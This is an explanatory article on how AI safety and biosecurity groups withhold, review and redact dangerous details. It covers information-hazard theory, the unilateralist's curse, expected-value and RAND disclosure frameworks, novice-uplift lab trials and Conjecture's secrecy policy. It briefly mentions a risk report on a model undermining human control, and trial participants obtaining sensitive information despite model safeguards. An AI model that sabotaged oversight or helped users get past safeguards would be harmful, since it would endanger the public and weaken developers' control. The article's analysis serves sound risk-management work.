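# How AI safety groups and writers withhold, review and redact dangerous details

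## What makes material sensitive, and the ways of limiting who sees it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers write about how an AI system might help someone build a weapon, escape its developer's control or disable services that a country depends on. This work sometimes gives them details that would help a reader cause the harm they are warning about.

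Research groups, AI companies and individual writers limit who sees dangerous details in several ways. Some keep whole results inside the organisation unless somebody decides to release them. Others show a draft to chosen readers first, black out a passage, or replace the example they have in mind with a deliberately vague one. Moderators of online forums sometimes remove posts. Military research, computer security and biology have older versions of some of these practices.

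### Two senses of "infohazard"

The central term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition leaves out false information, though that can hurt people too. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, rather than resort to secrecy, because the benefits of information so far outweigh its harms.

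Bostrom's term names a risk, but writers on AI safety usually shorten it to "infohazard" and apply it to the information itself, as in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. This shift causes little trouble, but using the word for two different kinds of harm causes more. The wiki gives an example of each: a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage, and an idea that does great mental harm to people. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the secrecy rules of an AI safety company, separates the two meanings: information that harms the person who hears it, who would rather not have heard it, and information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people.

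If information would harm the person who reads it, a warning at the top of the page prevents most of the harm, because readers can choose to stop. If it would harm other people, readers may want it, and a warning mainly shows them where to find it. Withholding, review and redaction are responses to this second kind of hazard. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, noted in its survey of writing on the subject that hazards to others are often the most worrying.

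### Attack methods, faster AI and security weaknesses

A text that describes a danger usually supports a general claim with specific details. The sensitive details are the ones that would be dangerous to share. In AI risk work, these are mostly attack methods, ideas that speed up AI development, or security weaknesses.

A method of attack can be dangerous as a general idea or in its specific details. Bostrom used "data hazard" for specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, and "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates risk even without a blueprint. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological risk, similarly distinguished new ideas from the details needed to carry out a known idea, and then divided the people who might receive them into the malicious and the careless. The careless matter more than one might expect, because a researcher might mention work she dropped as potentially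 catastrophic and an optimistic colleague might take it up. The distinction between idea and detail also determines how much editing can help. Vaguer wording removes most of the danger when it lies in the instructions, but even a one-sentence summary gives away a dangerous idea. Bostrom pointed out that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

Information can be sensitive even if it has already been published. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to sort through, and a respected analyst who singles out the most potent one saves them that work. Bostrom called this an attention hazard.

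Ideas that speed up AI development can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Conjecture worried that faster progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, would leave less time to make such a system safe. Its examples include code, techniques and theories that make it faster to train neural networks. A less obvious example is letting outsiders know that the company uses, or is interested in, a technique that is already published, which is an attention hazard inside a laboratory. The company expected its own safety research to produce insights that speed up development as a by-product. Bostrom's nearest category is the development hazard, in which the harm comes from progress in a field, whoever makes it. This harm is the hardest of these to demonstrate because, unlike an attack, a few months' acceleration has no date or victims.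 People who accept the need to hide attack methods can therefore still reasonably doubt the need to hide training methods.

A security weakness is a gap in the defences around something worth stealing or misusing, such as a company's code or a trained model. When Conjecture published its policy, it left out the section on how it stores and protects information, and said in brackets that it had done so for security reasons. Details of a weakness often lose most of their use to an attacker once it is fixed, and Nonlinear's survey records a norm in computer security against publicising a vulnerability before then. A description of an attack remains dangerous for as long as no defence against it exists.

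### Trade secrets and embarrassing facts

Organisations also conceal information for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Bostrom names two risks of this kind. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a firm's competitive position weakens because a rival obtains its knowledge. An embarrassment hazard is the risk that awkward facts come out and cause distress or damage a reputation. Both mainly harm the party keeping the secret, whereas releasing an attack method endangers people who had no part in the decision. Conjecture's policy covers insights about AI capabilities and explicitly excludes "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards".

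Outsiders have trouble telling commercial secrets from dangerous details. A technique that makes training faster is a trade secret and also speeds up AI development, so a company that withholds it protects its revenue and perhaps the public. Readers also can't tell from a black bar what kind of information it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a rare case in which an outside group saw the redacted text. METR, which evaluates AI models, read the full version of a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk that one of those models would act to undermine human control. The public version had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public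 safety", and METR would have added "operational security".

Those redactions at least had labels. The contents page of another Anthropic risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", so a reader of that page cannot tell what kind of material is missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also redacted an entire incident from a risk report, and the Claude model it had asked to review the draft criticised the decision. An incident might be dangerous to describe, commercially sensitive or simply embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which from the redaction alone. California's SB 53 also permits redaction for reasons other than danger. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information, but lets them redact it to protect trade secrets, among other grounds (Martinez,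 2025). Bostrom advised anyone considering restricting information to remember that such policies have often served special interests.

### From full publication to silence

Suppose a small research group has written a forty-page report arguing that someone could use an AI system to cause a catastrophe. The group estimates how many people would die and recommends precautions to governments. One paragraph describes the attacker's method in enough detail for a capable reader to start carrying it out. Ten people, all authors or their colleagues, have the full draft. This example omits the method because the choices compared below don't depend on it.

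| Restriction | What happens to the invented report |
|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can read all forty pages, the sensitive paragraph included. |
| Generalised text | The authors rewrite the paragraph so that it states the danger without the route to it. |
| Redacted text | The authors publish the report with the paragraph blacked out, and readers can see that something is missing. |
| Named readers | The authors send the full text to people on a list and to nobody else. |
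| Silence | The authors publish nothing and do not mention that the report exists. |

A group can combine these options, as Anthropic did when it published a redacted text and gave METR the full one. It can also postpone the choice by continuing the work without sharing it yet, which Nonlinear's survey lists as a separate response. Or it can decide early on not to look for the dangerous detail.

Readers of a generalised text may not realise that the writers know more than they wrote, whereas a redaction makes this clear. Redaction is therefore more candid but also riskier, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Restricting a text to named readers can sacrifice little when few people are able to act on the information. Crawford and colleagues observed that with some ideas, telling one key researcher secures almost all the benefit. Telling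 no one does more harm than it seems to. In one of their invented examples, researchers discover that a virus is more dangerous than anyone had thought and keep quiet so as not to inspire a weapon, while laboratories elsewhere go on handling the virus under the old safety rules.

### The unilateralist's curse

A restriction on who sees a text works only if everyone who has the text follows it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is difficult even among people who all mean well. When several people can each release an item alone, the decision is in effect made by whoever has the most favorable view of releasing it. The larger the group, the more likely that person is to have judged wrongly.

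Their model takes a few lines. Let *V* be the true value of releasing the item, counting benefits and harms to everyone, and suppose that *V* is negative. None of the *N* holders knows *V*. Each forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and releases the item if the estimate comes out above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, a given holder wrongly favours release with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). All *N* hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them releases the item is

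*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that publishing the sensitive paragraph in the invented report would do more harm than good, and that each of the ten people who hold the report has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the paragraph is about 65%. With five holders, the chance of release is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

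The calculation assumes that the holders' errors are independent, which is doubtful for a real research group because colleagues who trained together and discussed the same draft will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of release would be 10%, the same as with one holder. If their errors overlapped partly, it would be somewhere between 10% and 65%. The 10% error rate is only an illustration. Even so, adding more holders raises the chance of release as long as they do not all err together.

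Conjecture applied the same multiplication to secrets in general. If each of thirty people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all thirty do is 21%. Conjecture's calculation includes leaks from carelessness and bad faith, which Bostrom and colleagues deliberately left out of their model.

The number of people who know a secret can also grow because others can work it out for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that ending the secrecy would do enough good to justify helping countries that wanted the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps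 too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

The obvious remedy is for the holders to talk it over, but with an information hazard, a holder may have to disclose the item to discuss whether to disclose it. A holder who cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse. She estimates what the item is probably worth, assuming that she is the most optimistic person who has it, and requires a higher estimate before releasing it. In one version of the model, where values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the estimate that justifies release rises from zero for a lone holder to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Alternatively, the holders can agree to decide as a group, for instance by a vote.

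The curse also works in reverse. If every holder must consent to publication, one over-cautious person can block a text that ought to appear, so the error shifts from release to suppression. Suppose the paragraph is in fact harmless and useful, and each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. A rule of unanimity then suppresses it 65% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues raised a historical objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down, and it is far from clear that general deference to the group would have made things better. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have refused. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in support of the view in its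 title. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successful dissent may be more memorable than failed dissent, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. The objection weakens the case for deference as a general rule more than it weakens the arithmetic, and it applies less to a method of attack than to the Pentagon Papers, which were themselves the evidence the public lacked. Someone who has the invented report and believes people must hear about the danger can usually publish the argument and leave out the paragraph.

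## Deciding whether a detail is too dangerous to publish

Leaving the sensitive paragraph out of the invented report withholds the detail from people trying to prevent the catastrophe as well as from anyone trying to cause it. Whether to omit the paragraph depends on how much it adds to what a reader who intends harm could already find, how likely such a reader is, how bad the result would be, and what defenders and other researchers would gain from reading it.

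### An expected-value test

These considerations fit into one comparison. Suppose the authors are choosing between publishing the whole report and publishing it with the paragraph blacked out. Let *q* be the chance that, in the next ten years, someone who would read the paragraph tries to cause the catastrophe. Let *u* be the amount the paragraph adds to that person's chance of success, over what they could have managed with everything else available to them. *H* is the number of deaths if the attempt succeeds, and *G* is the number of deaths that publishing the paragraph would prevent, on average, by helping defenders and other researchers. Measured in lives, the expected value of publishing the paragraph is

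*V* = *G* − *q* × *u* × *H*,

and the authors should publish it if *V* is above zero. Counting everything in lives is crude, since much of what researchers gain is ordinary scientific progress, but the comparison needs a common unit.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose *q* is 1%, the attacker would succeed 10% of the time without the paragraph and 12% of the time with it, and success would kill a million people. Then *u* is 2 percentage points, and publishing the paragraph would cause 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200 expected deaths. If it would also save 50 lives through better defences, *V* is 50 − 200 = −150, and the authors should leave it out.

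The paragraph might also prompt an attempt that nobody would otherwise have made. If it raised *q* from 1% to 1.1%, the expected toll would grow by another 120. Redacting the paragraph would not remove all of that risk, because the rest of the report can also give someone the idea.

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Expected deaths from publishing, low to high |
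|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone tries (*q*) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 40 to 1,000 |
| Added chance of success (*u*) | 0.01 points | 2 points | 20 points | 1 to 2,000 |
| Deaths if it succeeds (*H*) | 200,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 40 to 1,000 |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the expected harm, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The report already estimates the number of deaths, and the authors can at least argue about how many people have both the wish and the means. But *u* could be close to zero if the method is in a textbook or the reader could never carry it out, and very large if the paragraph contains the one step that a capable person is missing. With the other inputs at their middle values, the decision changes when *u* crosses half a percentage point, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it that precisely.

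A group that is uncertain about *u* can be fairly confident that a detail is harmless and still have good reason to withhold it. Suppose the group is 90% sure that the paragraph adds only 0.01 points and thinks there is a 10% chance that it adds 20. The average is about 2 points, so the expected number of deaths is again about 200.

Comparing publishing the paragraph only with blacking it out also overstates *G*. If the authors could save 40 of the 50 lives by sending the paragraph privately to a few defenders, publishing it would save only 10 more, and the threshold for *u* would fall from half a point to a tenth of a point. This calculation leaves out the chance that a defender leaks the paragraph. An author who is the keenest to publish should also distrust her own estimate because of the unilateralist's curse.

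### RAND's forms and risk matrix

Few research groups would do this arithmetic for every paper. The Meselson Center, a unit of the American policy research organisation RAND that studies biological threats, needed a procedure for its own findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the two forms and the scoring table that resulted.

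The head of a project fills in the first form while writing the proposal. The first question is whether the work is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing one. Only those who answer "yes" or "maybe" have to complete the other questions about the hazard. They describe the information, the harm it might cause, who could exploit it and how severe the harm would be, then propose ways to reduce the risk and explain how the team plans to share its results. A second part of the form covers benefits, including those unrelated to the hazard that would be lost if the team dropped the work or restricted its results. The form usually takes less than half an hour.

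Some hazards only become visible once work has begun, so the team on an approved project completes a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It covers in more detail how new and accessible the information is, and the team rates four likelihoods from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). Other questions cover how well anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to whoever was responsible. Atanda and colleagues accept that a biologist may not have the expertise to answer these, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. The team completes both forms again at the end of the project, before publication, and the organisation's leadership checks for unforeseen hazards.

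The likelihood and consequence scores, once averaged and adjusted, determine the project's position on a five-by-five grid. The grid sorts projects into four risk groups, each with a recommended action.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions. |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous information, such as methods or sensitive datasets. |
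| High | Proceed, but release no results publicly and share them only with selected people who need them. |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research. |

For instance, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence falls in the intermediate group, so the team would publish its findings without the methods. Leadership can also pause a proposal it would otherwise fund until protective measures are in place. Atanda and colleagues describe the listed actions as a starting point. One of their expert advisers warned about sharing information with selected people, because once a government has it, controlling where it goes next is very difficult.

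The grid differs from the expected-value test in two ways. It doesn't score benefits, which leadership considers only when it reads the written answers and weighs them against the risk group. It also handles rare catastrophes badly, as Atanda and colleagues point out. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can receive the same score, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They recommend special care with very unlikely, very severe events and suggest calculating expected values directly. The invented paragraph is such a case. If its writers scored the chance of the catastrophe itself, every value of *u* in the table above would fall in the lowest band, and the grid would lead to the same advice whether the expected number of deaths from publishing was one or two thousand.

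To write the questions, the RAND team searched two research databases with a librarian's help and screened 438 peer-reviewed publications and 104 other documents. They consulted RAND specialists in biology, AI, information security and risk analysis, tried the questions on invented scenarios in a tabletop exercise, and did dry runs on real RAND projects. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and it does not report what the dry runs found, such as how often two assessors gave the same project the same score. The framework is therefore better evidence of which questions a careful organisation thinks it should ask than of whether the answers are right.

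The project's head makes the initial judgment and has an interest in publishing. Leadership can convene a review board that includes outside experts when a hazard looks new, severe or hard to judge, but the board only advises, and the organisation makes the decision. Leadership also has to recognise a difficult case from a form that the project's head filled in. Repeating the forms reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it, because the same person fills them in each time.

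### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The RAND forms include questions about how accessible a piece of information is but give little guidance on when accessibility matters. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a fuller account of both *u* and *G*. The paper responds to a dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the release of its larger GPT-2 text-generating models for fear of misuse. Critics objected, drawing on computer security, that attackers would build their own versions anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold outside computer security.

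To judge how much a publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it independently or learning it from other attackers. They then ask whether the attacker could understand the publication and use it. Some texts contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without money, equipment and further knowledge. The readers who matter most are therefore those with enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone".

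Different kinds of detail help different readers. A deep scientific insight mostly helps very capable groups that couldn't quite reach it alone. Working code helps less capable people, since an expert could write it from the paper. In the invented report, *u* is therefore an average over different readers. The paragraph helps neither a government weapons laboratory that already knows the method nor someone who couldn't follow it, so its authors should picture a reader between the two.

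Defenders may also be unable to use what they read, or may already know it. Publication helps them most when it brings new people to work on the problem, when a good defence is possible, and when that defence is easy to distribute. Software meets these conditions well, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering details favours attackers even more, since a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

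Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI research is less like software than AI researchers had assumed, and judged that publishing it would, in a significant fraction of cases, do more to increase misuse than to prevent it. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. It is harder for people to stop recognising one another by voice than to install a software patch. Detection tools offer limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade them. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are well placed to make the discovery themselves.

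Their reasoning depends on the kind of AI misuse, and they wrote when the main worries were fake text and imitated voices. When someone uses an AI system to attack software, a patch may well fix the weakness, so the case for telling defenders is strong again. Their conclusion also covers only part of *G*, because they deliberately left out all benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. They warned that these benefits could outweigh a security loss.

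One of Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendations conflicts with the expected-value test as most people would apply it. An author might reason that another group will publish the same detail within months, so publishing it now adds almost no risk. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Their advice guards against a real failure, in which ten groups each publish because they expect one of the other nine to. But a group that withholds a detail when nobody will follow its example gives up the benefits of publishing and delays the harm by a few months at most. The advice is much stronger where the groups talk to one another, or where a funder or journal can hold them all to the same rule.

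### Whether text is what attackers lack

If an attacker has plenty of information but lacks something else, such as practical skill or the right equipment, *u* is small and removing a paragraph protects few people. The historical evidence is ambiguous. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which one of the group's leaders started after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing bacteria, but never carried out the planned attack. Open scientific literature helped guide the programme but was not enough to complete it.

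AI models have made it possible to study the question by experiment. METR notes that by early 2025 one of OpenAI's models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether such advice would help an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this so far. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used cannot replicate by itself, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular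 biology?*

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests switched off. Nobody received a protocol or any technical instruction. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

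So few people finished that the main result is not very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they used a statistical model to combine all five tasks and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also tended to get further through the procedures, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

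Suppose, for illustration, that the sensitive paragraph helps an attacker as much as the AI models helped a novice on one of these tasks, starting from a 10% chance of success. The central estimate makes *u* 4.2 percentage points, or 420 lives lost in the example. At the top of the interval, 1,620 lives are lost, and at the bottom the paragraph makes the attacker less likely to succeed. A trial with 153 participants and eight weeks of laboratory time can't settle a publishing decision that depends on half a percentage point.

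Novices may have failed because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing. Some of the evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, accordingly treats real uplift as an improvement in what an untrained person can competently do. Its participants carried out a bacterial experiment at the bench.

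*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, complicates this explanation. It examines chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task in the Active Site trial, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing anything by hand. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as asking for the correct ones, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the manual step could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the about 21% implied by the earlier figures.

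Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the failure on bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They acknowledge that the people with faulty plans might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, at least 31 of the 60 participants in this task lacked correct information at a decisive point, despite having the whole internet and several chatbots. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, described the models as rapidly giving plausible but wrong answers, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This gives writers deciding whether to publish a paragraph a reason to take attention hazards seriously, since a short, correct account of the right choice would have helped those participants a good deal.

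Studies of work done entirely on a computer find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The study had only 57 participants and included no physical work. It suggests that AI helps most with the stages that consist of reading and reasoning, which are also where a published detail is useful.

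None of these experiments tested the effect of publishing a text. In the Active Site trial, both groups could read the open scientific literature, so the comparison measured what a chatbot adds to published text. The trial's closest evidence on the text itself is that 5 of the 76 novices in the internet group finished the core sequence with online material and a stocked laboratory. To measure what redaction achieves, researchers would have to give one group a full passage and another group a redacted version, using a harmless procedure. They would also need participants with some training, because Shevlane and Dafoe's argument implies that a graduate student in a neighbouring field may gain far more from learning a missing step than a novice who has never used a pipette.

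The trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Active Site adds that people generally consider the trial's virus simpler to build than influenza. But participants worked alone, could study only during sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

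The models have also changed since 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a set of hard virology questions where virologists averaged 22.1%, and Hindustan Times puts the latest models at 55% to 61%. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, and the review still describes the laboratory evidence as mixed. Better models could raise or lower *u*. If a chatbot will supply the missing step, redacting it achieves less, and 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting such information despite the models' safeguards. But a chatbot that explains a difficult paper also makes the paper useful to more readers.

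Text may matter least in biology, because so much of the work happens at a lab bench. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some software weaknesses take very little expertise to exploit once the right code is public. Ideas for training AI systems faster reach readers who already have the skill and the computers to use them. An author therefore can't assume from the Active Site trial that a detail of either kind would be of little use to someone who meant harm.

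## Written secrecy rules inside research groups

Unlike someone writing a single paper, a research group must decide repeatedly what to leave out, while work is unfinished and often after several people already know the result. In its July 2022 policy, Conjecture tried to settle in advance who may know about a project and who can change that list of people. The company published almost all of the policy, so outsiders can see how the rules work step by step.

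### Conjecture's levels, lists and coordinator

Conjecture's rules bind employees, interns and outside collaborators. They cover only insights about AI capabilities, so they would not apply to the attacker's method in the invented report. Conjecture wrote that it should explicitly extend their scope before hiding anything else, which makes it harder for staff to call something an infohazard merely because it is inconvenient.

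Every project gets a disclosure level, a label that states who may see it.

| Level | Who may know |
|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals whose names are on a written list |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the company's staff or another AI safety organisation |
| Public | Anyone |

The company told staff to use the private level sparingly, because a group's boundaries are vague and nobody can keep track of every conversation. Where possible, it assigned secrecy levels to whole projects or collections of code, since people can remember one secret more easily than a hundred. The drawback is that harmless findings become secret along with the dangerous one in the same project.

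Each secret or private project has an access document listing the people or groups who know about it. Someone who stops working on a secret project stays on a separate list, because they still know about it. The document also lists "whitelisted" facts, which the members have agreed to share with a wider group. Everything else about a secret project is secret. The company acknowledged that the document is itself a minor security risk, presumably because it would show an intruder whom to approach.

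Conjecture's infohazard coordinator had access to every secret and private project. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, held the role, with three named successors. He settled doubts about what counted as related to a secret. His access also meant he knew what the company was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone.

The company asks staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that restate the policy. Anyone who intentionally breaks the policy is fired immediately, including senior leaders, but the company encourages people who make a mistake to report it quickly. The coordinator, who is the chief executive, decides whether a leak was intentional and must be open about that decision with everyone who shares the secret. If he is the suspect, the next person in line, who is his subordinate, judges the case, and the company may bring in outside reviewers.

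### One project from creation to publication

Suppose a researcher at the company is working on a public project about how neural networks store facts and notices something that might make training faster. Under the policy, she takes the idea privately to the project leader or the coordinator. They can split off a secret project to find out how dangerous the idea is. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal.

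The coordinator and the leader of the new project then discuss what information it covers, what forms that information already exists in, who knows about it, who should know, and which level it should have. They write the access document and move any existing notes to a folder that only the listed people can open. From then on, members prefer talking to writing, because written documents leave traces that people forget about, such as a shared file's editing history, which keeps deleted passages.

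A month later the researcher wants help from a colleague. She asks the project leader and then tells the other members, who can object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. He can also refuse when nobody objects, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something about the colleague that the others don't.

Suppose the experiments show that the gain in speed is small and that the finding about stored facts would help other safety researchers. The members can then propose a more open level, but they need substantial agreement.

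| Change of level | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |

Conjecture was still recruiting the outside reviewers when it published the policy. The people it had in mind included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who all work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Once the reviewers approve a paper and it is published, staff have to assume that the information will stay public. They can make a public project secret again, but visibly withdrawing it may attract attention to it.

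Closing a project is therefore much easier than opening one, and a single over-cautious member can block publication before any outsider has voted. A commenter under Conjecture's forum post noted that secrecy becomes harder to relax as more people learn a secret, because each of them has to consent, even though widely known secrets are the most likely to have leaked already.

### Admitting that there are secrets

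Conjecture did not want its staff to lie about its secrecy policy. Under a rule it called "meta-honesty", employees should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should say that they follow a policy of hiding some information and explain why. At a conference they describe the public projects and may add that others exist, even if they work on none of them. The rule needs this permission because if only people with secrets mentioned the policy, mentioning it would identify them.

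Other advice in the same document fits the rule less well. The company told staff that talking about other work is usually safer than implying that an infohazard exists. An outsider who asks a vague question may therefore not learn that staff are withholding something, because they admit it only when asked directly.

The company expected secrecy to be hard on its staff, who were mostly immigrants and generally young, and who spent much of their social life talking to colleagues about projects. It treated this as a security problem too, since people who are stressed or isolated are more likely to reveal secrets. It considered giving people on secret projects some open work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project but not the details. It also discouraged staff from confiding in romantic partners, because every colleague would then have to trust those partners.

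### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture used its leak calculation to justify hiding projects from most of its staff. It tried three values for the chance that a given person keeps all the company's secrets. The middle column below shows its results for 30 people, which are correct, and the right-hand column shows the results of the same multiplication for a secret that only five people know.

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Chance that all 5 do |
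|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets it shares with everyone will leak. That doesn't follow if each person is 99% reliable, because thirty such people would probably keep a secret. At 99.9%, the chance that all thirty keep it is 97%. Conjecture gave no evidence for any of these rates and did not say what period they cover. If each person is 95% reliable over one year, the chance that none of the thirty leaks in three years is 1%.

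Like the model of the unilateralist's curse, the calculation assumes independence, in this case that one person's slip doesn't change the chance that others will slip. But colleagues who all misunderstand the same rule will all break it, and when slips cluster like this, the calculation overstates the chance of a leak. If either everyone leaks or no one does, thirty people who are each 95% reliable keep the secret 95% of the time.

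The figures also don't show what the company gains by dividing up its secrets. Suppose it has six, and anyone who knows a secret has a 5% chance of leaking it. If all thirty people know all six, each secret has a 79% chance of getting out, and the company can expect to lose 4.7 of them. If only five people know each secret, the chance is 23% and the expected loss is 1.4. But if the six groups of five don't overlap, the chance that at least one secret gets out is still 79%. Dividing up the secrets mainly limits how much each leak gives away. The coordinator weakens this protection because he belongs to every group and could reveal all six.

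### The reviews Conjecture promised

Conjecture promised to discuss the policy every quarter in a meeting of the whole team, and to write better guidance on choosing a level after trying the rules for some months. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a later version on the company's website, keeps the quarterly review but drops the promise of better guidance and does not include the guidance. Members still need a strong majority of "external trusted sources" before they publish, but the policy no longer names the proposed outsiders or otherwise identifies these sources. The editing seems to have been light, since one passage gives the line of succession by job title and another still gives it by first name.

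The company published one follow-up, *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective on its first eight months. It reported that the policy was binding on all employees and that other organisations had praised it, but that none of them had publicly committed to anything similar. The company knew of only one that had adopted a policy privately. The retrospective came out in November 2022, nearly four months after the policy, and does not mention the result of any review. No later report of a review seems to have appeared.

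A reader of Conjecture's post asked for an update in about six months, but noted that the company might struggle to give one without leaking something. Under the policy, even most employees should ideally not know how many secret projects exist, so the company could hardly publish the number. But it could have reported how long decisions took and how many accidental disclosures staff admitted to. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rules prevented any leaks or how much they slowed the research.

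### METR's six confidentiality levels

METR evaluates AI models, so AI companies give it access to unreleased models and share information about their business. In a February 2026 account of its practices, METR described six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. These levels cover its funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies as well as the models.

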